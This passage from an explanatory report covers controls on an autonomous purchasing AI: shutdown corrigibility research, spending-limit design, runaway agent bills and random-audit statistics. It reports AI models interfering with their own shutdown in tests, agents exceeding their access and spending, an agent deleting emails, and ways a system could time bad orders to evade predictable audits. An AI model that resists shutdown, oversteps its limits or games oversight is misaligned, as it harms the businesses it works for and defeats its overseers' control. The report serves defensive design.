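|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the stop alone | 90% | 2 | 6 | 2.4 |
| Interfere with it | 10% | 1 | 5 | 4.6 |

A system that maximises the average number of jobs done interferes with the stop. Thornley's system instead compares the options separately for each length of run. Leaving the stop alone gets more jobs done whether the run is short (2 against 1) or long (6 against 5), so the system leaves it alone. It acts as if it couldn't affect how long it runs. This works even if nobody wants the jobs done.

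The reasoning holds only if interfering with the stop hinders the system's work. Thornley thinks it nearly always does, because interference uses time or computing power that could go into the work. But a plan might block the stop by accident without hindering the work, and then the system would have no reason to avoid that plan. Having more than one way to stop the system makes such an accident less likely to matter.

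Thorstad's main objection is that performance suffers, because people often want a system to keep itself running. In his example, an agent collects coins on a small grid. The game lasts two steps, or five if the agent reaches a button that extends it. An ordinary agent learns to reach the button and collect both coins. An agent trained on Thornley's principle chooses at random between the short game and the long one, so it collects fewer coins on average. The loss has no upper limit, because adding coins to the long game doesn't make the agent choose it more often. Cullen, Thornley and colleagues, who trained agents of this kind in 2026, acknowledge the problem. Their agents did almost as well as possible only when compared with the best result for each length of game.

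At the wholesaler, such a system might not save its work before a planned power cut, which would be a nuisance. Whether that drawback is worth accepting depends on how likely the system would otherwise be to interfere with being stopped, and Thorstad and Thornley disagree about how likely that is.

### Putting the stop first

In several formal results from 2025, the system no longer weighs being stopped against completing its task. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) replaces the single score with several, which the system considers in a fixed order. Keeping the off switch working ranks above the task, so no amount of success at the task can make up for disabling the switch. The proof covers the version of the off-switch game with private information, and it doesn't require the system to be uncertain about what people want. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete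 Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) combines the three ideas in its title. Non-Archimedean utilities are scores in which no amount of one good can outweigh another.

*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) presents a method for converting an existing goal into one under which the agent accepts shutdown. The paper claims that the converted goal meets four of the five conditions Soares and colleagues set for the stop button. It also describes an extension for the remaining condition, that any new systems the agent builds must also obey the stop.

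Soares and colleagues warned that a system told to give absolute priority to preserving its shutdown behaviour might use enormous resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down. The proofs are also hard to apply to real products because they concern systems whose goals a designer can write down exactly. A language model acquires its tendencies from training, and nobody can simply install a ranking of goals in it.

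### How to interpret the shutdown tests

In tests, some AI models have interfered with their own shutdown. One possible explanation is that they have acquired something like a drive to continue. Another is that their instructions to finish a task and to allow a shutdown conflicted, and it was unclear which took priority.

Most of the evidence that Thorstad reviews favours unclear instructions as the explanation for AI systems' interference with shutdown. In the most comprehensive study, by Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2026), an explicit instruction to allow the shutdown reduced interference to 0% of runs with OpenAI's GPT-5 and 2% with its o3. xAI's Grok 4 still interfered in 72% of runs, but this fell to 2% when the instruction took priority over all others. Researchers at Google DeepMind eliminated interference in three leading models by making the instructions even clearer.

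The result was the same when the models were told that they were being shut down because a more capable system would replace them. A model with a strong drive to survive should have resisted more on learning this.

That is only partly reassuring, because Omohundro's argument doesn't depend on a drive to survive. His chess robot resists because it can't do its task when it is off, and a model that puts finishing its work ahead of a shutdown has the same reason to resist. Better wording helps, but someone has to think of it beforehand. Even at the remaining 2%, an emergency stop that relied on the model's cooperation would fail about one time in 50, which is too often.

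Thorstad draws a narrower conclusion about extreme risks. The tasks in the study were harmless, so the results provide little evidence about whether a model would resist a stop that people urgently requested to prevent a disaster. He also warns against generalising from a single study of a single task.

### What developers train for

Developers now address shutdown in the documents that describe how their models should behave. OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec rules out self-preservation and evading shutdown as goals in their own right. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, asks Claude not to undermine people's ability to correct, retrain or shut it down. Claude may object openly or refuse to take part in something it considers wrong, but it may not resist shutdown. Anthropic wants this priority to hold whether or not Claude doubts its own judgment. In the off-switch game,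 by contrast, the system's reason to defer disappears as it becomes certain. Anthropic's approach is closer to ranking the stop above the task.

These documents describe the companies' aims, which training may not achieve. *The Veto Variable* says it is plausible that rewarding deference and penalising attempts to avoid shutdown produces models that stay correctable. It is not yet known whether the behaviour carries over to situations unlike those in training.

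Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár argued in 2023 that a trained AI system will probably avoid being shut down when a new situation gives it many options. Many different goals would produce the same good behaviour in training, and most of them would favour something other than shutting down in such a situation. The argument assumes that the system is equally likely to have learned any of these goals, which Thorstad finds implausible. A model that has learned not to steal a garden snake, for example, will probably not steal an albino snake either, even if albino snakes never came up in training. Language models fit his view in that they handle new situations fairly well, though not perfectly.

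The wholesaler can't settle this question and probably can't retrain the model. It can state in the system's instructions that a stop overrides every task, even one that is nearly finished, and explain why. But the stop itself must not depend on those instructions. In the monthly drill, the colleague who checks the logs can also look at what the system did between the alarm and the halt. If the system did anything to delay the stop, the wholesaler should keep it switched off and report the incident to the developer.

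## What does a hard spending limit guarantee, and how does it fail?

Unlike an emergency stop, a hard spending limit doesn't depend on anyone noticing a fault. If the wholesaler's system orders toner at full pace all night, the limit should still hold the day's spending to $250,000. Many products sold as spending limits can't guarantee this.

### The exact guarantee

If every payment has to pass one enforcement point, and that point reserves the money before each payment goes out, total spending in a period can't exceed the limit. The enforcement point handles each order like this:

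1. Check the balance, which is the limit minus the money already spent and the money reserved for unfinished orders.
2. Reserve the order's maximum cost, including tax and delivery. If it doesn't fit in the balance, block the order.
3. Send the order.
4. Settle it by recording the actual cost as spent.
5. Release whatever is left of the reservation.

Suppose the system has spent $240,000 today and proposes a toner order that could cost up to $1,900. The enforcement point reserves $1,900, which leaves $8,100 for other orders. The toner ends up costing $1,760, so the enforcement point releases the unused $140, which leaves $8,240.

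The limit holds because step 2 never lets spent and reserved money together exceed it, and step 4 can't raise that sum, since it replaces a reservation with an actual cost that is no larger. An order also has to count towards the day the system placed it, even if the invoice comes a week later.

### Two orders at once

*Agent libOS* (2026), a design for software that runs agents, distinguishes a reservation, which sets money aside for an order, from a preflight check, which only rejects an order that exceeds the remaining budget. Both methods work if orders arrive one at a time and the system records each cost immediately. But if $1,500 is left and two sub-agents each propose a $1,200 order at the same moment, both orders pass the preflight check and the wholesaler overspends by $900. If 20 orders of $2,000 arrived together with $2,000 left, it would overspend by $38,000.

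Checking and reserving therefore have to be a single step that nothing can interrupt. Programmers do this with a lock, which makes the second order wait until the software has recorded the first reservation. By then only $300 is left, so the enforcement point blocks the second order.

Khan (2026), in *Token Budgets*, tested spending limits with several agents sharing a budget. A version that checked the remaining budget without reserving any of it overspent in all 30 trials, while a version with a lock overspent in none of 30. Khan also collected 63 confirmed cases of agents overrunning their budgets, mostly from public reports about open-source software. These cases show that overruns recur in many products, but they can't be used to estimate how common overruns are, because he looked for projects with cost problems.

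His own fix uses the programming language Rust, whose compiler rejects code that tries to spend the same budget twice. For a single agent, a four-line counter worked just as well. Unlike the counter, the compiler protects against a programmer who forgets the lock.

### When the maximum is unknown

Providers of AI models charge by the token, a short piece of text, so nobody knows exactly what a request will cost until the model has finished its answer. In one trial in *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026), an agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens had used 56,000 when the monitor halted it, because the monitor compared usage with the budget only between actions. Spending can exceed such a limit by the cost of one action, or of several if they run at the same time.

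The operator can avoid this by reserving generously, but that ties up money. Khan's simplest method reserved about four to six times the actual cost. In his example, a business whose agents cost it $500 a day would have to set aside $3,000. A more exact estimate added roughly one to two seconds to each request.

Even a generous reservation can be too small for reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. Khan warns that providers may bill for hidden reasoning that the cap on the answer's length doesn't cover. He recommends using the provider's own controls on reasoning as the main limit for such models.

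The wholesaler's purchases are easier to limit. Each order can state a maximum total, and the wholesaler can refuse to pay an invoice above it. An order with the price "to be confirmed" has no maximum, so the enforcement point should refer it to the buyer.

### Per order, per day and in total

Different limits catch different faults. The total and the computing budget in this table are new invented figures.

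| Limit | The wholesaler's figure | What it prevents | What can still happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per order | $2,000 | One huge order | Hundreds of orders just below the ceiling |
| Number of actions | 20 orders a minute | A sudden flood of orders | A steady stream of bad ones |
| Per day | $250,000 | A very expensive day | Moderate waste every day |
| In total | $3 million, until a manager renews it | Waste that continues unnoticed for months | Useful work stops if nobody renews the limit |
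| Computing | $300 a day for use of the model | An agent that reasons in circles | Bad orders that take little reasoning |

A normal day's orders come to $200,000. If the system starts to overpay by 20%, it spends $240,000 a day, wasting $40,000 without ever reaching the daily limit. It would reach the total limit after 12.5 days instead of the usual 15, which might prompt the manager to ask why.

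A fast fault, by contrast, can use up the day's money in just over six minutes, since 20 orders a minute at $2,000 each comes to $40,000 a minute. The daily limit then stops the loss, but it also blocks all legitimate purchasing until midnight. An additional hourly limit would leave some money for the rest of the day.

If the limit resets at midnight, a fault lasting from 11:54 p.m. to 12:06 a.m. could let the system spend $480,000 without breaking either day's limit. A limit on spending over any 24-hour period would prevent this.

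The enforcement point also has to count the full amount an order commits the wholesaler to pay, not just the first payment. A three-year printer lease at $1,000 a month should count as $36,000 against the limit.

### A meter that lags

The commonest failure is a meter that runs behind the spending. The limit then keeps comparing new orders with an old total. The most it can overshoot is

spending rate × delay

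If the wholesaler's meter were 10 minutes late, the system could exceed its daily limit by $40,000 × 10 = $400,000. That is more than the $250,000 limit, and the day's spending could reach $650,000.

Setting the limit a little lower wouldn't help here, because the possible overshoot is larger than the whole budget. The wholesaler would also have to slow the system down. At two orders a minute, the system could spend at most $4,000 a minute, or $40,000 during the delay. A cut-off at $210,000 would then keep the total within $250,000.

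When a meter lags, it is usually because it counts bills instead of orders. The wholesaler's enforcement point has each order's maximum cost before the order goes out, so it doesn't need to wait for a bill. Cloud companies, which rent out computers and AI models, often add up charges later.

### What cloud companies offer

Amazon's cloud division, AWS, lets customers set budgets, but the billing data behind them can be up to 24 hours old, according to InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* (2026). A budget can trigger an automatic action, such as restricting an account, but only after the customer has spent the money.

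Google moved closer to a true limit in March 2026, when *Giving you more transparency and control over your Gemini API costs* (Stephen and Babar, 2026) announced monthly spending caps for projects that use Gemini models. PPC Land's *Google finally adds Gemini API spend caps after billing chaos hit devs* reported that the caps were enforced with a delay of about 10 minutes and that customers had to pay for any excess in that time.

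By late July, Google was previewing caps for four cloud services, including Gemini and a platform for agents. IT Brief UK reported that the caps should act within minutes, though some fixed fees would continue after the cut-off. According to Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets*, a blocked service restarts when the next budget period begins, usually on the first of the month. A faulty agent that nobody has repaired could resume spending. In August, Axios' *Google targets AI sticker shock with new tools* (2026) described monthly limits that pause an agent's requests in Gemini Enterprise, a business product, once the budget runs out.

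Google Cloud advises customers to set the cap slightly below the amount they can afford, because enforcement isn't instantaneous. A small margin is enough for a hobby project that spends a few cents a minute, but the margin for a busy agent should be based on its highest possible spending rate.

These caps cut off spending after a delay, so they are much better than an email but don't meet the strict guarantee. Prepaid credit comes closer if the provider stops work when the credit runs out, but many accounts buy more automatically. In *AI makes mistakes, too*, Albergotti (July 2026) described how his programming agent got stuck in a loop while he was travelling. OpenAI charged him $5 at a time, on some days more than 20 times, until the bill was just short of $500. He had never set a limit on the automatic top-ups.

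### A large bill for a small job

One of the best-documented runaway bills comes from May 2026. InfoQ's account relies on records published by the network engineer Lan Tian. Somebody gave an agent full access to an AWS account and a deadline for scanning DN42, an experimental network run by hobbyists. The agent decided it needed five powerful servers, each with 48 virtual processors, and equipment to divide the work between them. It then applied its setup file repeatedly, creating duplicates each time.

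The operator found out a day later, when AWS charged the card $6,531.30. AWS later reduced the bill to $1,894. People in the DN42 community estimated that a server costing $5 a month could have done the same job.

A limit on actions could have prevented this, but a budget based on day-old billing data could not. AWS lets an organisation block an account from starting expensive types of server, and the block applies as soon as the agent requests one. AWS also records each server start within minutes, long before the cost appears in the billing data, so InfoQ recommends alerts on new servers as well as on spending. Limits on actions also help wherever else costs are reported late. If an agent may start at most three servers at $1 an hour, it can't spend more than $72 a day on them, even if the bill arrives much later.

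Ye and Tan describe a larger loss from 2025, in which two agents kept asking each other for clarification for 11 days and ran up a $47,000 bill. They repeat the story from another source and don't name the company, so the evidence for it is weaker.

### Warnings that people can dismiss

On 2 May 2022 a trader at Citigroup's London business wanted to sell a basket of shares worth $58 million. He typed 58 million into the field for the number of units, which created a basket worth $444 billion. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority and Prudential Regulation Authority described what happened next in notices they published in May 2024.

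Citigroup had both hard and soft limits. The hard limits blocked $255 billion of the basket. For the remaining $189 billion, the trader saw a pop-up with 711 warnings. Only the first 18 lines were visible, and he could dismiss the pop-up without scrolling down. That part of the order then went to an algorithm that sells large orders in portions, which sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the order.

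The two regulators fined Citigroup a total of £61.6 million. The Financial Conduct Authority criticised the lack of a hard block that would have rejected the whole basket. No trader at the firm could have had a good reason to sell $444 billion of shares in one order, so rejecting it required no human judgment.

A soft limit is still useful as an early signal. The wholesaler might want an email if spending reaches $200,000 by lunchtime. But the person or program whose order has just hit the hard limit shouldn't decide whether to exceed it. An agent that receives a warning can retry with the option "proceed anyway", and it may do so because its task is to place the order.

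### Small orders with an enormous total

The American trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million on the morning of 1 August 2012. According to an October 2013 order from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the firm had installed new trading software on seven of its eight servers. The eighth still contained an old function that nobody had used for years, and the new software's settings activated it by accident.

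The old function broke customers' orders into small ones and sent them to the market. It should have stopped when each customer's order was complete, but years earlier Knight had moved the part of the code that counted completed shares, so the server kept sending orders. Knight made over 4 million trades in about 45 minutes while processing 212 customer orders. By the end, it had bought about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own.

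The trades averaged about 100 shares each, so a limit on the size of single orders would have blocked almost none of them. Knight needed a limit on their total. The account where the unwanted shares accumulated had a $2 million ceiling, but Knight hadn't connected it to any software that could block orders. Employees could watch the positions on a screen, and orders continued to go out as the positions rose far past the ceiling.

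Knight's staff also made the fault worse by removing the new software from the seven servers where it worked properly. Those servers then began to malfunction like the eighth. A hard limit would have stayed in force while the staff looked for the cause.

### What trading rules require

Knight broke the Market Access Rule, Rule 15c3-5, which the SEC had already adopted in 2010. It was the first firm the SEC penalised under the rule, and it paid $12 million. The rule requires brokers with access to a stock exchange to have controls that check orders before they go out. These controls must block orders that would take a customer or the firm past a preset total credit or capital threshold, and reject orders that are clearly wrong in price or size or that look like duplicates.

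When the SEC adopted the rule, it explained that firms should count entered orders against the threshold, instead of waiting to see which ones lead to trades. This is the same idea as a reservation. With limited exceptions, the broker must also keep the controls under its direct and exclusive control, so a customer can't loosen them.

The European Union's rules on algorithmic trading, in force since 2018, are more detailed. Delegated Regulation 2017/589 requires limits on the price, value and volume of orders and on the number of messages a firm sends to an exchange. Firms must count every order toward these limits as soon as they send it. They must also have limits based on their capital and risk tolerance.

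Two of the EU's requirements would suit other self-governing systems. The first limits repetition. After a set number of automatic executions, the trading system must switch itself off until a designated employee switches it on again. The second covers exceptions. A firm may send an order that its limits have blocked, but only temporarily and in exceptional circumstances. The risk department must first check the order and a designated person must authorise it, so the trader who wants it can't approve it alone.

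The wholesaler does not have to follow these rules when it buys paper, but it could easily copy them, for instance by pausing purchasing after 1,500 orders in a day and letting only the finance department raise the daily limit.

### Contracts for agents and sub-agents

Researchers have begun to write such limits into an agent's task. Ye and Tan's contracts specify the inputs, the expected output, the tools the agent may use, the criteria for success and the conditions for termination. They also limit time and each resource, such as tokens, web searches and money. The contract ends if the agent exhausts any one of these budgets. A monitor outside the agent enforces the limits, and the agent receives updates on what it has left so that it can economise.

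Ye and Tan tested this on 70 programming problems. Agents with a contract used 90% fewer tokens on average and solved 52.9% of the problems, compared with 60.0% for agents without one. With so few problems, the lower success rate could be chance or a real effect of the contract. The contract also allowed only three rounds of revision instead of six, so the token budget alone doesn't explain the reduction in tokens.

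Limits become harder to enforce when an agent delegates work. If the wholesaler's system starts ten sub-agents and each may spend $50,000, they can all stay within their limits and still spend $500,000 together. Ye and Tan therefore require that the sub-agents' budgets add up to no more than the parent's budget. They suggest holding back 10% to 15% for unexpected costs and returning unused money to a common pool.

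Returning money can break the guarantee. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) shows this with a budget for two payments. Suppose the wholesaler allows sub-agents A and B one payment each.

1. B makes its payment.
2. A sends its payment to a supplier, but the supplier's reply gets lost.
3. After a while, the software assumes that A has failed and returns A's money to the pool.
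4. B receives this money and makes another payment.
5. A's payment turns out to have gone through after all.

The wholesaler has now made three payments from a budget for two, although each step looked reasonable. Zhu and Wang propose keeping the money reserved while the outcome is uncertain. A timeout isn't evidence that a payment failed, so the software may release the money only after reliable confirmation that no payment took place. Otherwise it has to write the money off. *Agent libOS* similarly charges the maximum when it can't determine what an action cost.

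Because of this caution, a supplier that never answers can tie up part of the budget permanently. Zhu and Wang tested their method with simulated crashes, lost messages and repeated messages, and spending stayed within the budget every time. They haven't tested it in a working business, and it relies on every payment passing through a single gateway.

They also prove that a shared balance can't stay fully usable if the connection between its users breaks. If two warehouses lose contact and both see the last $2,000, either both must wait or both might spend it. The wholesaler can give each warehouse its own share in advance so both can continue, but then one may run out while the other still has money left.

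### Mandates for agent payments

Payment companies face a related problem when an agent shops for somebody who isn't present. The seller needs proof that the buyer allowed the purchase, and the buyer wants to limit what the agent can spend.

Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, uses digitally signed records called mandates. If the buyer is present, she signs a cart mandate fixing the exact items and the price. If she isn't, she signs an intent mandate beforehand, setting conditions such as the kind of product, the highest price and the time allowed. A separate payment mandate shows the bank or card network that an agent took part. OpenAI and the payment company Stripe announced the Agentic Commerce Protocol in the same month. Their agent receives a payment token instead of the buyer's card number, and the token works only for one seller, up to a set amount and until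 a set time.

A signature makes a mandate hard to forge or alter, so the agent can't raise its own price limit. But a seller can't tell from a valid signature what else the agent has bought. If the wholesaler signs 200 mandates for up to $2,000 each, it has authorised $400,000, and each seller sees only its own mandate. Zhu and Wang point out this gap in AIP, another protocol for identifying agents. AIP can attach a dollar ceiling to an agent's permission and lower it as the agent delegates work, but it doesn't keep a running balance, so other software has to add up the payments.

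The wholesaler therefore needs a daily limit at a point that all payments pass through, such as its own enforcement point or a dedicated bank account. A bank account holding $250,000, with no overdraft and no automatic transfers, is a crude but effective second limit. It wouldn't cover purchases on credit, which are invoiced a month later.

### Limits that creep upwards

Operators often raise a limit for a good reason and forget to lower it. The wholesaler might need to spend $400,000 a day before the school year starts, but if the limit stays that high, it allows twice a normal day's spending for the rest of the year. An increase should therefore have an end date.

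Sometimes the provider raises the limit. Google moves Gemini customers to higher tiers, with higher limits, based on their cumulative spending and account age. A runaway bill adds to cumulative spending, so it can help an account qualify for a higher limit.

This happened to the Australian consultant Jesse Davies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google Cloud customer wakes up to $18,000+ bill despite $7 budget*. An attacker found one of his old applications online and used it to send more than 60,000 requests to Google's models. His A$10 budget only triggered an alert, which reached him the next morning. His account also had a cap of A$2,000, but when spending passed half of that, Google automatically moved him to a tier with a cap at least ten times as high. The bill reached A$25,672.86, which Google apparently waived later.

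A limit that rises automatically with spending can't contain a spending fault, though it makes sense for a growing business that doesn't want its service to fail on a busy day. Operators should find out whether their provider raises limits automatically and, if they can't switch this off, set a separate cap that only they can change.

### Work left half-done

A hard limit can stop a job after the system has paid for only part of it. Suppose the system orders 30 printers for a customer and reaches the daily limit before it orders the cables. The customer can't use the printers until at least the next day. An agent in a data centre might run out of budget halfway through moving a database, leaving some of the data in the old location and some in the new one.

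The wholesaler can avoid most such cases by reserving money for the whole job before the first order goes out. If the printers and cables together exceed the limit, the system should order neither. For jobs whose cost is hard to predict, the wholesaler can set aside a small budget that the system may use only to finish safely or to undo what it has started. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026) similarly proposes that, for agents that manage computer networks, each level of autonomy should come with its own budget and its own duty to reverse changes.

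If several agents share a capped account, one agent's overspending can cut them all off. Giving each task its own budget prevents this and makes it easier to see which agent is spending the money.

### Harm that costs nothing

The agent that deleted a safety researcher's emails spent almost no money. A purchasing system could send the wholesaler's confidential prices to a competitor, cancel a valuable supply contract or wipe the stock records without spending anything. An agent with no budget left can often still send messages and change files.

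Limits on the number of actions cover part of this gap. Zhu and Wang's budgets can count things other than money, such as changes to a live system or disclosures to a particular recipient. The wholesaler might let its system cancel at most five orders a day and delete no records. A limit of five is sensible for cancellations because each one does limited damage. But a single email can reveal confidential prices, so only a policy that blocks it beforehand can prevent the harm.

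## Why audit at random, and how many actions must be checked?

An order for 40 office chairs can pass every automatic check and still break the policy. Suppose it goes to an approved supplier, costs $1,800 and fits the day's budget, but the warehouse already has 60 chairs that nobody is buying. The order breaks the rule "buy only what the business needs", and somebody has to look into it to find that out.

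A random audit lets the wholesaler estimate how often the system breaks policy, including in ways that no software checks for. It also keeps the system from predicting which orders will escape inspection, since any order, large or small, may be chosen.

### Why not audit in some other way?

Auditing all 1,000 orders at ten minutes each would take the wholesaler 167 hours, a day's work for 21 people. They would tire of it as quickly as people who approve orders all day.

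A fixed audit schedule costs less than random audits but can miss faults. If the auditor always checks the first 30 orders of the morning, the audit will never catch a fault that affects only night-time orders, even if the system has no information about the audit. A system with access to the schedule could also place its doubtful orders in the afternoon.

The auditor should check the orders that the system reports as doubtful in addition to the random sample, and count the two groups separately. If the system reports 20 of 1,000 orders and five turn out to be bad, the auditor learns nothing about the other 980, which include every order where the system is confident and wrong.

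For the sample to be random, software outside the agent has to draw it, preferably after the orders have gone out. It should draw from the enforcement point's list rather than the agent's own log, because an order missing from the log could never be selected.

### The chance of finding a bad order

Let *v* be the share of orders that break policy and *n* the number of orders audited. Each audited order is fine with probability 1 − *v*, so all of them are fine with probability (1 − *v*)ⁿ. The chance of finding at least one bad order is therefore

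1 − (1 − *v*)ⁿ

If 1% of the wholesaler's orders break policy, a day's 30 audits have a 26% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰) of finding at least one of that day's ten bad orders. A 95% chance takes 299 audits, or about ten days' work.

| Share of orders that are bad | Bad orders a day | Chance that 30 audits find one | Audits needed for a 95% chance | Days needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 | 3% | 2,995 | 100 |
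| 0.5% | 5 | 14% | 598 | 20 |
| 1% | 10 | 26% | 299 | 10 |
| 5% | 50 | 79% | 59 | 2 |
| 20% | 200 | 99.9% | 14 | Less than 1 |

In each of the first four rows, about 100 bad orders go out before the wholesaler has a 95% chance of finding one, because the 3% audit rate gives every bad order a 3% chance of selection however many others there are. On average, 33 bad orders go out by the time the auditor finds one, which costs $6,600 at $200 each. If the wholesaler can't afford that, it can double the audit rate to halve the loss.

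The audit has a 97% chance of missing a single bad order among 1,000. Random audits are therefore a poor defence against a rare disaster. Preventing one calls for a rule that blocks the order or a person who must approve it first.

The formula assumes that each audited order is drawn independently from an endless supply, so the auditor can check slightly fewer when the sample is a large part of a short list. If 10 of a day's 1,000 orders are bad, a 95% chance of finding at least one requires checking 258 orders instead of 299. In a worked example from *Planning*, a chapter on sample sizes for auditors, a 3% error rate among 1,000 items requires a sample of 94, compared with 99 under the simple formula. Election auditors face the same problem, and Aslam, Popa and Rivest (2007), in *On Estimating the Size and Confidence of a Statistical Audit*, derived an easily calculated upper bound on the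 sample they need. The sampling guide from GAO, the audit office of the United States Congress, includes tables of the chances of finding at least one error.

The number of audits needed depends less on the total number of orders than people tend to expect. A company with 100,000 orders a day also needs only about 299 audits to detect a 1% rate of bad orders. But the auditor then checks only 0.3% of orders, so about 330 bad orders go out, on average, before the auditor finds one.

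### What a clean sample proves

Suppose the auditor checks 30 orders and finds nothing wrong. The wholesaler can't conclude that the system never breaks policy. It can work out how high the rate could be without making a clean sample very unlikely, by solving (1 − *v*)ⁿ = 0.05 for *v*. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* gives the solution for medical trials in which no patient suffers a certain side effect:

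*v* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For 30 orders, this is 9.5%. A shortcut, the rule of three, replaces the formula with 3/*n*. It works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* recommends the rule to surgeons and quotes it from a 1983 paper by the Canadian statistician Hanley, "If nothing goes wrong is everything alright?"

By the rule of three, 30 clean audits put the upper limit on the rate of bad orders at 10%, or 100 a day. Ten clean days (300 audits) lower the limit to 1%, and a clean month (900 audits) lowers it to 0.33%, or about three bad orders a day. These are 95% limits, meaning that if the true rate were higher, the audits would find no bad orders less than 5% of the time.

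Even when the auditor finds bad orders, the estimate of their rate is rough. Six bad orders in a sample of 300 suggest a rate of 2%, but the true rate could easily be anywhere from about 0.7% to 4.3%.

All these figures assume that the auditor recognises every bad order he or she checks. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns medical researchers to ask how thorough a search was before they are reassured by finding nothing. The programmers tested by Dissanayake and colleagues fixed only about 40% of hidden errors. If the wholesaler's auditor does no better with bad orders, the chance of finding one in a day's 30 audits drops from 26% to 11%, and ten clean days put the upper limit on the share of bad orders at 2.5% instead of 1%. The wholesaler can measure how many bad orders the auditor catches by planting some, as it would for reviewers. Even a perfect auditor will miss bad orders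 if the records are wrong.

The ten-day figures also assume that the system hasn't changed. If its developer updated the model last night, 270 of the 300 audits checked the old version, and the wholesaler has only one day of audits on the new one.

### Checking large orders more often

So far every order has had the same chance of selection, but a bad $2,000 order costs the wholesaler a hundred times as much as a bad $20 order. The auditor can instead make each order's chance of selection proportional to its price, a method GAO's guide also covers. With 30 audits for $200,000 of orders, or one for roughly every $6,667, a $2,000 order has a 30% chance of selection, a $200 order 3% and a $20 order 0.3%.

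| Ten bad orders in one day, each costing | Chance of finding one with equal odds | Chance of finding one with odds based on price |
|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | 26% | 97% |
| $200 | 26% | 26% |
| $20 | 26% | 3% |

The system would gain little by splitting a $2,000 purchase into ten orders of $200, because the auditor would still have a 26% chance of selecting at least one of them.

Ten days of audits that find no bad orders now put the upper limit on bad spending at about 1% of the money, or $2,000 a day, rather than at 1% of the orders. To estimate the number of bad orders, the auditor has to weight each one found by how unlikely it was to be audited. A bad $20 order counts as about 333 orders, because only one in 333 orders of that size is audited, while a bad $2,000 order counts as three or four.

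PCAOB's *AS 2315*, an American standard for auditors of company accounts, calls one sample more efficient than another if it achieves the same objectives with fewer items. Selecting orders by price is efficient for protecting the wholesaler's money, but it is a bad choice for rules unrelated to money, such as a ban on buying from a certain country, which a $20 order can break as easily as a $2,000 one. The wholesaler might therefore choose 20 orders by price and the other ten with equal odds.

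### When cheating stops paying

An audit can also prevent violations, at least among people. Suppose one of the wholesaler's human buyers can make $100 by steering an order to a friend's company. If an auditor finds out, the buyer has to give up the $100 and loses another $1,900 in fines and wages. Call the gain *g*, the loss *L* and the audit rate *a*. On average, cheating earns the buyer

(1 − *a*) × *g* − *a* × *L*

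This falls to zero when

*a* = *g* / (*g* + *L*)

Here the threshold is 100 / 2,000, or 5%. At the wholesaler's present rate of 3%, cheating still earns $97 − $57 = $40 on average. The wholesaler could audit just over 50 orders a day instead of 30, or raise the loss to about $3,230, which would make 3% enough. If its auditors recognise only 40% of the cheating in the orders they audit, the threshold rises to 12.5%.

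The formula assumes that the buyer knows the audit rate and cares only about the average result. Many people wouldn't cheat for $100 whatever the audit rate, and a few would cheat at a 10% rate because they don't expect to get caught. Field experiments can test whether people respond to audits as the formula predicts.

### The inspection game

Audits cost money, so the wholesaler also has to decide whether to audit. Game theorists call this situation an inspection game. Suppose an audit costs $5 of the auditor's time, an undetected bad order costs the wholesaler $250, and an audit that finds the order recovers the loss.

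| | The buyer is honest | The buyer cheats |
|---|---|---|
| The wholesaler audits | Wholesaler −$5, buyer $0 | Wholesaler −$5, buyer −$1,900 |
| The wholesaler doesn't audit | Wholesaler $0, buyer $0 | Wholesaler −$250, buyer +$100 |

No pair of fixed choices is stable. If the wholesaler never audits, the buyer cheats, so the wholesaler does better to audit. If it always audits, the buyer is honest, so each audit wastes $5 and the wholesaler does better to stop. The only stable solution is for both to act at random, each with a probability that leaves the other with nothing to gain by changing. The wholesaler audits 5% of orders, which makes cheating and honesty equally good for the buyer. The buyer cheats on 2% of orders, which makes an audit's expected saving 2% of $250, or $5, the same as its cost.

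Oddly, a higher fine doesn't reduce cheating in this game. If the buyer's loss doubles to $3,800, the wholesaler needs to audit only 2.6% of orders, so it audits less, and the buyer still cheats on 2%.

The wholesaler can avoid this by committing to an audit rate in advance. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) builds on a 1966 result by Michael Maschler, in which the inspector announces the rate and uses a "roulette wheel" or similar device to make each decision, so that everyone can verify the odds. If the wholesaler commits to 5%, or slightly more, the buyer's best response is to be honest every time. In the example, the wholesaler's average cost per order falls from $5 to 25 cents.

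The commitment to audit has to be real, because an honest buyer gives the wholesaler no immediate reason to continue. After a year without a bad order, the purchasing manager will be tempted to give the auditor other work. Stopping the audits is harder if software draws the sample automatically, under a rule that the manager can't change alone.

### When the other side can count

Melvin Dresher studied a harder version of the game for arms control in 1962. The inspector has a limited number of visits to spread over a longer period, and the other side can count them. In an example with three days, one visit and a single violation, the violator gains 1 point if the violation succeeds and loses 1 point if the inspector is there that day. In von Stengel's solution, the inspector should visit on the first day with probability 25%, the second with 25% and the third with 50%.

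- Somebody who violates on the first day succeeds with probability 75% and fails with 25%, which is worth 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5 points.
- Somebody who waits for the visit and violates the day after succeeds if the inspector comes on the first or second day, which is also worth 0.5 points.

Both plans benefit the inspected party, and neither is better than the other. With so few visits, the inspector can't remove that benefit, because no violation can be caught after the last visit. In von Stengel's version with a committed inspector, the inspected party obeys the law while any visits remain and then violates it at every opportunity.

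The wholesaler would create the same weakness if it selected 30 orders as they came in and the system could tell when the auditor had reached 30. If that happened by three o'clock, the system could order anything until midnight without an audit. The wholesaler can avoid this by drawing the sample after midnight from the whole day's orders.

Von Stengel also proved that the inspector's best schedule doesn't depend on how many violations the other side intends or has already committed, as long as the penalty for each is proportional to its reward. This is useful because an inspector rarely knows what earlier inspections missed.

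### Fixed rules and random checks

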